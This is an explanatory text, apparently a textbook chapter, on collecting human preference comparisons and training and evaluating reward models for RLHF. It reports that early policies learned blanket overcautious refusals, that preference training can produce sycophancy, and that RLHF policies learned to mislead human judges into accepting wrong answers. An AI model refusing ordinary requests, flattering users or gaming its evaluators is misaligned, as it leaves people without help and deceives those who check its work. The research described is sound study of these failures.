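Labellers need to know what "better" means. Bai and colleagues asked labellers for the more "helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them interpret the words themselves. They hoped that a diverse crowd would make up for the lack of close supervision. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead gave labellers pages of guidance on ranking responses by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

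Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) asked human reviewers and an AI judge to compare 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63.3% of pairs, but on which was better creative writing in only 40.0%. These figures are rough because the sample was small and each pair had only one human reviewer.

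A narrow question also produces a narrow preference model. When Bai and colleagues trained one model mainly on helpfulness and another mainly on harmlessness, each did much worse than chance on the other's comparisons. The two criteria can favor opposite responses. If a burglar asks how to pick a lock, for example, an explanation is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. A model trained on both kinds of comparison could handle both.

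#### The "more harmful" question

To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two responses. This choice also identifies the less harmful response, so for a single pair the researchers can reverse the label without losing information.

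Problems began on the next turn, because the conversation continued from the response the worker had picked. Suppose one response to the would-be robber calmly explains why the plan would ruin several lives, and the other offers a few tips. If the worker picks the tips, the next two responses both continue a conversation in which the assistant is already helping with the robbery, and nobody sees how the conversation might have gone after the calm response. After a few turns, the data contain comparisons between bad and worse responses, but few between decent and excellent ones.

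Many policies trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and earns a very good harmlessness score. The policies' scores support this explanation, since they were near the top of the range in the training comparisons for harmlessness but still in the ordinary part of the range for helpfulness.

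The researchers wanted an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They called this a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained almost no examples of one policy doing this better than another. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and they recommend that other teams ask for the best response instead.

But that wording confused workers in early trials and led to errors, because they had to provoke harmful responses while picking the least harmful one. Bai and colleagues also didn't run the same project with both wordings, so we can't tell how much of the overcaution came from the question's wording and how much from refusals being easy to learn.

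### Ties and degrees of preference

Lambert describes two common preference scales. The Arena-style scale has five points, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so the labeller had to lean one way. A forced choice gives a label for every pair, but if the labeller sees no difference, that label is close to random. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the worker had chosen the weakest available preference, then weighted the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was.

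Ignoring ratings of preference strength is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, in which score gaps describe how often people prefer one option, not how strongly. For example, people nearly always choose a summary over a copy of it with a typo, though they prefer it only slightly. A researcher who treated "slightly better" as a small score gap would be estimating something different from one who counted choices.

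Ties account for much of the disagreement between judges. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, using roughly 100 pairs in each language. When neither side called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. They picked different winners in the other 7% to 12%, although the paper concludes that judges disagree only about whether a pair is a tie or a win. People and AI judges may also have different thresholds for calling a tie. *Aya Model* found that people called ties more often than GPT-4 did.

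Arena's *AutoEval Scores* notes that a tie may mean either that both responses are strong or that both are weak. To find out which, a developer has to ask another question.

### Who should judge

Researchers usually check a set of comparisons by measuring how often two judges agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, a level of agreement that Bai and colleagues call poor. The researchers had chosen the crowdworkers for how well they wrote and had not filtered them by agreement.

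The Bradley-Terry model can convert these agreement percentages into score gaps. Suppose every judge picks A over B with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two judges then agree, by both picking A or both picking B, with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 73% agreement, p must be about 0.84, which implies a score gap of 1.65. For 63%, p must be about 0.76, which implies a gap of 1.13. Like a small score gap, low agreement can come from close pairs or careless judges, but it can also come from judges with different values. The percentage alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

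Since two people guessing between two options agree half the time, researchers often report *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common answers, 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. Perfect agreement gives 1.

#### Crowdworkers, users and experts

In recent studies, how often people agree with each other varies widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of pairs of chatbot responses, even with ties allowed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 crowdworkers judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared replies to people with dementia on 400 items and reached a kappa of 0.52.

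Users judge answers to their own questions and know what they were trying to achieve. They are also anonymous and unaccountable, so Arena filters out voters whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Researchers can instruct, train or replace crowdworkers, but crowdworkers may know little about the subject.

Experts cost more than crowdworkers and still disagree. When three experts scored 72 research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. Even so, crowdworkers' judgments can differ greatly from experts'. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reran text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement with the papers' own human coders averaged 0.199, while AI models' averaged 0.329. The tasks involved sorting texts into categories rather than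 choosing between responses, so the results show only that crowdworkers can miss what trained coders see.

#### AI judges

A language model can compare responses far more cheaply than a person can, and on many tasks it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores. The AI judge in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* matched the majority of three human raters 81.3% of the time, and the one in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the crowd's majority 72.0% of the time.

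Agreement with a majority is higher than agreement with one person, however, because a majority vote removes some of the noise. The judges above agree with each other 73% of the time, but a fourth judge exactly as good would agree with the majority of the three about 79% of the time. An AI judge that agreed with the majority 79% of the time would therefore be no better than one more person.

A fairer test measures how well the AI judge and a single person each agree with the same group. *STATe-of-Thoughts* removed one worker at a time and found that, in 84.1% of cases, the AI judge agreed with the remaining workers at least as often as the removed worker did. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) ran a similar test with 468 crowdworkers and 900 chatbot responses. On the same kind of scale from chance to perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.583 against the workers' average score, while individual workers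 averaged 0.320 against the mean of the others. These results are good evidence that an AI judge can replace a single crowdworker on tasks like these.

AI judges can differ widely in how often they agree with people. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 items. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, and Claude-4-Sonnet only 50.0%. Comparing AI judges with each other might not reveal such a difference. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate for humans. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with people, so their consensus may come from shared habits.

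*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises evidence that AI judges favour their own writing, perhaps because it's familiar. Swapping the two responses tests whether their order affects the verdict. In the creative-writing study, the AI judge gave the same verdict after a swap on 76.7% of pairs when judging how well the responses followed instructions, and on 83.3% when judging quality. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and drop the pairs where the verdict changes or count them as ties.

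An AI judge can also pick the right response for a bad reason, since with only two possible answers it can often guess correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written explanations with human critiques of the same pairs. Two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave flawed explanations for 26% and 34% of their correct choices. These rates are approximate because another model measured the similarity between the critiques. Rewarding judges during training for matching the human critique as well as the human choice made them more accurate.

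A preference model trained on users' votes can predict their choices better than a general-purpose judge. Arena reports that its model, trained on millions of comparisons, predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5. The model has this advantage because it learns to copy voters' choices, including their mistakes.

### Length, style and tone

Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, estimated this effect by adding style to the Bradley-Terry fit. For a comparison between a model on the left and one on the right, the formula becomes

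P(left wins) = σ(s(left) − s(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z's measure differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how much the corresponding difference affects the vote, and the fit estimates the γ's together with the models' scores. The fit can separate the γ's from the scores because the same model writes long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

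For length, z starts as the difference divided by the total:

(left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Comparing an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 500 gives 20/1020, or 0.02. Comparing an answer of 40 tokens with one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33, so the same 20-token difference counts for much more when the answers are short. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that the γ's would be comparable.

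Length had a γ of 0.249, and lists, headings and bold text had 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. One rescaled unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers are typically one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.405 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so A should win about 54% of the time when the answers are equally long. When LMSYS left length out, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

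When the fit included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the style, because an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be right. LMSYS acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to separate style from quality.

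Tone has a similar but smaller effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to label the tone of Arena answers in 2025 and added tone and emoji to the fit. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time before any adjustment. In the full fit, the γ for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emoji had almost no effect. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

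The same technique works for other biases researchers can measure. When Arena began interrupting one-model chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May 2026 it added a feature for each bias. Scale AI also adjusts for how long each answer took to load. The corrections don't always carry over to other tasks. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it went back to the ordinary fit for those comparisons while it studied the difference.

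### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied this using the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 label the responses for features such as truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people chose. Agreement was among the best predictors. In separate tests, people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

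In this data, as on Arena, the person who wrote the prompt was also the judge. Someone who has just stated an opinion has a reason to like a response that shares it, and a different judge might not. A regression can't fully separate flattery from the cases where the user was right, even with truthfulness as a feature. An experiment can separate them better by using a factual question, keeping the two responses the same, and changing only the opinion stated in the prompt. If the judge's preference changes with the opinion, the judge is rewarding agreement.

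Judges who weren't part of the conversation can also rate directly how much an answer agrees with the user. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained experts and AI models rated how far emotional-support answers soothed, reframed or endorsed. The models' endorsement ratings agreed with the experts' average with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.65. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether users simply prefer answers that endorse more. A policy trained on unchecked preferences may learn to flatter, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

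### Errors that judges cannot see

Judges can only penalise errors they notice. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, even though clicking a link would have revealed the error.

Training can make such errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a policy's output was correct, before and after the policy went through RLHF. The outputs were answers to questions about long passages and computer programs, and the researchers knew which were correct. RLHF made the policy better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Nobody had trained the policy to deceive, but its reward for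 the reading questions came from a model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and answers that merely looked right earned some of that reward.

The time limit probably made the judges worse, but paid labellers work under time pressure too. Comparing judgements with known answers, as this experiment did, is the most direct way to detect the problem. The researchers also tried probing, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probing had worked on models trained to mislead on purpose, but it did not work here, where the misleading was unintended.

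Most real prompts have no known answer. In July 2026 Arena described a way to check the facts in some responses. It sampled about 170,000 comparisons, extracted more than two million factual claims from the responses and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. In ordinary text chats, about 87% of the claims were true and responses averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of responses with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

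The models that voters preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate. Arena now offers a ranking that fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both the votes and the fact-checks, with a default weight of 25% on the fact-checks. The response with the higher average probability of truth does better in the fact-check. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false. A response without checkable claims therefore can't lose the fact-check, so the votes have to penalise responses that are unhelpful because they avoid such claims. As the weight on the fact-checks increases, the scores of most top models fall.

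This addresses a different problem from style control. Arena argues that clear, well-presented writing deserves some reward and that the danger is polish that hides mistakes, so it measures the mistakes directly. The method covers only claims that a web search can settle. It can't be used to check whether a comforting message was honest or career advice was sound, so those comparisons still depend on what the judge could notice.

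## Training a neural preference model and checking it before use

Collections of chatbot comparisons are far too small to fit a separate score to each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that estimating N scores reliably requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For the responses in HH-RLHF, N log N is about four million, roughly 25 times the number of comparisons in the collection.

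Even with a much larger collection, the table would have no entries for the new responses a policy keeps producing during training. The score therefore has to be a function of the response's text.

Sports analysts face the same difficulty with a newly formed team, and they predict its strength from features such as its line-up and budget. In 1973 Springall proposed a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the score is a weighted sum of features, so fitting it only requires estimating the weights. Suppose the features of a response are its length in hundreds of words, weighted 0.2, and its number of factual errors, weighted −1. A 300-word response with one error scores −0.4, and a 100-word response without errors scores 0.2, even if nobody has compared either with anything. It is hard to list the features that make a message comforting or a joke funny, but a neural network can learn them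 from the comparisons.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model reads text as tokens. For each token it calculates a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which depends on the text up to that point. The output layer then turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the model's prediction of the next token. To make a preference model, developers swap this layer for one that produces a single number:

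s = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the response, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes this as the most common design. Developers use the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the last hidden state depends on the whole prompt and response. The constant b doesn't affect comparisons because it cancels when we subtract one score from another.

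If h contains 4,096 numbers, the new layer adds only 4,097 parameters. Training usually also adjusts the rest of the network, so that h comes to contain the information that predicts people's choices.

The preference model gets much of its ability from the language model it starts from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many preference models under the same conditions. Those that started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a model known for its mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those that started from Llama models ten times as large. Performance also depended on the comparisons used for training. One collection gave better results on safety and staying on topic, another on factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every starting model.

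### The loss, with numbers

The *loss* is a number that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice:

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Some papers and programs use the equivalent form ln(1 + e^(s(rejected) − s(chosen))).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. The *push* is 1 minus the probability, or 0.38. It is the slope of the loss and measures how strongly this comparison raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. Training computes how each parameter of the network affects the two scores, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to widen the gap.

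| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the person's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points pushes the scores about seven times as hard as a pair it ranks correctly by 2 points. This concentrates learning on the model's mistakes, but also on the labellers'. If a labeller picks the worse of two responses whose scores correctly differ by 2, the comparison pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88.

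Developers have also tried training on how strongly people preferred one response to another. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the gap inside the formula. In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 and another rated 2 might have a margin of 3. With our gap of 0.5, that margin would raise the push from 0.38 to 0.92, and the push would not fall to one half until the gap reached 3. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once they had more data.

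### One short pass through the data

Lambert says that developers most often train a preference model for a single *epoch*, or one pass through the comparisons. *RRC* (2026) still did this, using 40,500 comparisons in batches of 256, which comes to about 158 updates.

A network with billions of parameters can memorise which response won in each pair. On the first pass every pair is new, so the network can lower the loss only by learning something that carries over from one pair to the next. On later passes it can also lower the loss by memorising individual choices, including the careless ones, which doesn't help it judge new responses. But a second pass isn't always harmful. Eight of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through the data twice, and models trained for more than one epoch also did well when used to train policies.

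Rankings can cause the same memorisation within a single epoch. When InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight of the 36 pairs. Shuffling the pairs through the dataset would have trained the model on each response eight separate times, much like making eight passes over the data. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so they contributed to a single update. This also saves computation, because the network can score each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of the 36 pairs.

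The developers also averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as one with four (6 pairs).

Another solution is to treat the ranking as one observation. In the Plackett-Luce model, the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Lambert says the chatbot Starling used this model. If three responses have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. For two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

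### Preference models that write out their reasons

A preference model can also keep its output layer and still generate text. A *generative preference model* reads a prompt and two responses, usually writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict, A or B. It works like the AI judges used in place of labellers, except that developers train it on comparisons.

The training is itself a form of reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require anyone to write example assessments. For each pair, the model writes several assessments. Each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded choice and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts match, each matching assessment gets +0.58 and each of the others gets −1.73. Training then makes the matching assessments more likely and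 the others less likely.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied this method to pairs of short stories from Reddit. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's written reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. Models that reasoned before judging were also more accurate than models trained to answer immediately, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The correct answers came from a gold model, a larger preference model used in place of human readers. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs.

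Training on verdicts alone also rewards lucky guesses, so Wang and colleagues rewarded assessments that matched human critiques. Because critiques are expensive, they trained a second model to predict this reward for pairs without critiques, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Their 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy across seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 64.8%. In comparisons scored by four AI judges, a policy trained with this judge won 52% and lost 39% against one trained with the verdict-only version, and the rest were ties.

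Neither design is better at everything. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, models that output a single score were more accurate at around 8 billion parameters, averaging 66% to 69%. But a single-score model with 70 billion parameters reached only 71.8%, while their own generative model reached 73.0% with 32 billion. This is only weak evidence that generative models gain more from size, because the models had different training data. Accuracy also depends on the task. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of long responses, found that single-score models led overall, but generative models scored over 90% on mathematical reasoning, where most of the others scored only around 70%.

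Generative models need more compute because they write an assessment for every pair, while a single-score model only reads each response. Their verdicts must also be converted into scores if the training algorithm needs a reward for each response. One method, which *RRC* used as its main point of comparison, is to take the probability the model assigns to its verdict. Wang and colleagues instead ran a knockout tournament between the responses to each prompt, eliminating a response after two losses.

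*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines features of both designs. The model takes one response at a time and uses its ordinary output layer to give a probability to each mark on a scale. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3, the chosen response gets probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the rejected one gets 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that the chosen response has the higher mark is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 63%, and training raises this chance. A wide spread of probability across the marks means the model's rating is uncertain, and two separate peaks may mean the labellers disagreed.

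### Accuracy and its ceiling

Before using a preference model, developers test it on held-out pairs, which are comparisons they set aside before training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. The held-out pairs should come from prompts that were not in the training data, because otherwise the model may already have been trained on one of the responses.

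No model can reach 100% accuracy when labellers disagree. The best possible model always picks the more popular response, so its accuracy equals the chance that a single labeller picks that response. By the same conversion as before, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers puts this ceiling at about 84%, and 63% agreement would put it at about 76%. An accuracy of 74% would therefore be nearly perfect if labellers agreed 63% of the time, but mediocre if they agreed 73% of the time.

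The highest accuracy a preference model can reach is above the rate at which two labellers agree, because a second labeller makes random errors and a perfect model doesn't. Something similar happened in Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant, where the largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

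Small differences in accuracy mean little on small test sets. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often people choose each response. To check this, developers group the held-out pairs by predicted probability. Among the pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen (a score gap of 1.39), people should choose that response about 80% of the time.

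Suppose they choose it only 70% of the time. The gap should then have been 0.85, so the model is overconfident. If all its gaps are too wide by the same factor, multiplying every score by 0.61 fixes the problem. The accuracy stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed. But the correction can affect the policy, because training subtracts a KL penalty from the score, and inflated scores make that penalty relatively weaker.

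Anthropic's preference models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. These results apply only to the range of scores in the held-out test pairs, and a policy that trains long enough can produce responses with much higher scores.

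### Harder pairs

A preference model can be accurate on average and still have a weakness that the policy will later exploit. Anthropic's models, for example, became less accurate when both responses had high scores, probably in part because good responses differ less from each other and were scarce in the training data. A policy produces more such pairs as it improves.

RM-Bench tests whether a preference model can tell substance from style. The more elaborate and heavily formatted response is correct in its easy pairs and incorrect in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for many models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a policy could have raised its score from this model by adding formatting to wrong answers.

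Later models from the same developer did much better. In one family of newer Skywork models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.3% on easy pairs and 54.8% on hard ones. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.9% and 70.1%, so nearly all the improvement from size was on the hard pairs. Another 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 97.6% and 93.5%.

### Benchmarks and what their scores predict

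Benchmarks let developers compare preference models on the same pairs. RewardBench, the first widely used one, is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. In five of its six parts, the preference model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the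 original.

The table gives some of the 2025 results, in percent. The first and last models output a single score, and the other two are generative judges.

| Part of the test | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
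| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The hardest part tests precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter u. In a comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026) a year later, the small Skywork model was still the best single-score model. It beat a 32-billion-parameter judge working from written rubrics (82.3%) and a reasoning model of the same size (70.1%). Wang and colleagues measured 83.4% for GPT-5 without any special training as a judge.

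Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Malik and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%, using the better of two ways of asking for a judgement, while Wang and colleagues scored it at 71.2%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties questions.

Preference models with higher benchmark scores tend to be better at choosing among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt in a set of standard tests, then had each of 113 preference models pick one response per prompt. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

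The benchmark was much less informative for training a policy. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 preference models. The weakest ones gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they started from a different language model than the policy did, or learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading preference model instead of using the model itself. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

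### When the right order is enough

All these accuracy tests check only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a preference model only needs to learn this order. If we replace every score with its cube, the gaps between scores change, but the highest-scoring response stays the same. A developer who wants to find the best response therefore doesn't need correct win probabilities, and perhaps doesn't need the Bradley-Terry loss.

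Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It splits each comparison into two examples, labels the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser, and learns to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The score is the log-odds of being a winner. In our example with scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the classifier would give the two responses a 77% and a 67% chance of being winners. Its loss would push the first score up by 0.23 and the second down by 0.67, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would push both by 0.38 in the same directions. If the classifier labels both responses correctly, it also gets their order right, so its error rate on pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on winners and losers.

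The classifiers' training labels count a mediocre response as a winner if it faced a terrible one. Sun and colleagues tested in more than 12,000 runs whether this matters. Gold models stood in for labellers and mislabelled 5% to 38% of pairs, and each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and the Bradley-Terry models won only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Real data probably have more errors than that, since an accuracy ceiling of 84% means that each labeller disagrees with the popular choice 16% of the time.

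Single labels also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, as does the Bradley-Terry loss. Such comparisons produced better preference models in these experiments, especially when the responses to one prompt were all very similar. However, the labeller was simulated, and a person might find it meaningless to compare a poem with a tax calculation. The result also may not carry over to a whole language model trained on comparisons, because the preference models here were small networks and decision trees that worked from fixed numerical summaries of the text.

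### Accurate scores that train a policy slowly

Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose a policy gives two equally likely responses to a prompt. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, each update changes that number in proportion to

probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

If the better response scores 1 and the worse one 0, this gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for the better response. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it gives 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Both sets of scores rank the responses correctly, but the second produces updates one-fiftieth the size.

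Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into theorems in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They measure the spread of the scores by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. Their first theorem says that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. It follows that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate preference model, but quickly with a very inaccurate one if that model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. Unlike the proof of the first theorem, the proof of this second result covers only the simple kind of policy in our example.

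Multiplying all the scores by a constant would increase their variance, so the researchers first put all their preference models on a common scale. The problem remains when a model gives widely different scores to responses the policy almost never writes but nearly equal scores to those it does write.

In the main experiment, an existing preference model stood in for true human preferences. The researchers trained five new models on its choices, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They also compressed the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the resulting cases. Accuracy on other responses was measured on UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

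| Scores used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect model worked better than the true scores. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the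 negative correlation may not hold in general.

Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment with public preference models, the least accurate one had the highest variance, and the score it assigned rose the most, but true quality did not rise to match. Longer training with an imperfect model can make true quality fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. When a model is used to pick the best of several finished responses, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice, which agrees with the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

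In the table, the model trained only on other responses does better on the public dataset than the one trained on the policy's responses, by 76.2% to 63.0%, but it does worse on responses the policy writes. Developers should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on fresh responses from the policy they intend to train. The results may not hold for another policy, since the best public preference model in these experiments differed from one policy to the next.

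Generative preference models can also be more accurate yet less useful for training. Raychev and colleagues used their story judges to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the winner more likely. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak Elo score with a judge that answered at once than with a more accurate judge that reasoned first. For judges and policies with 4 billion parameters, the peaks were 961 and 803. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had not been trained on comparisons.

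This doesn't prove that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. The gold model used to measure quality also answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared some biases with the judges that did the same. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Training a new policy with an old preference model

A policy can perform well even if the preference model used to train it is flawed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for such flaws by freezing a trained preference model and using it to train a new policy from scratch. If the model captured the goal, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

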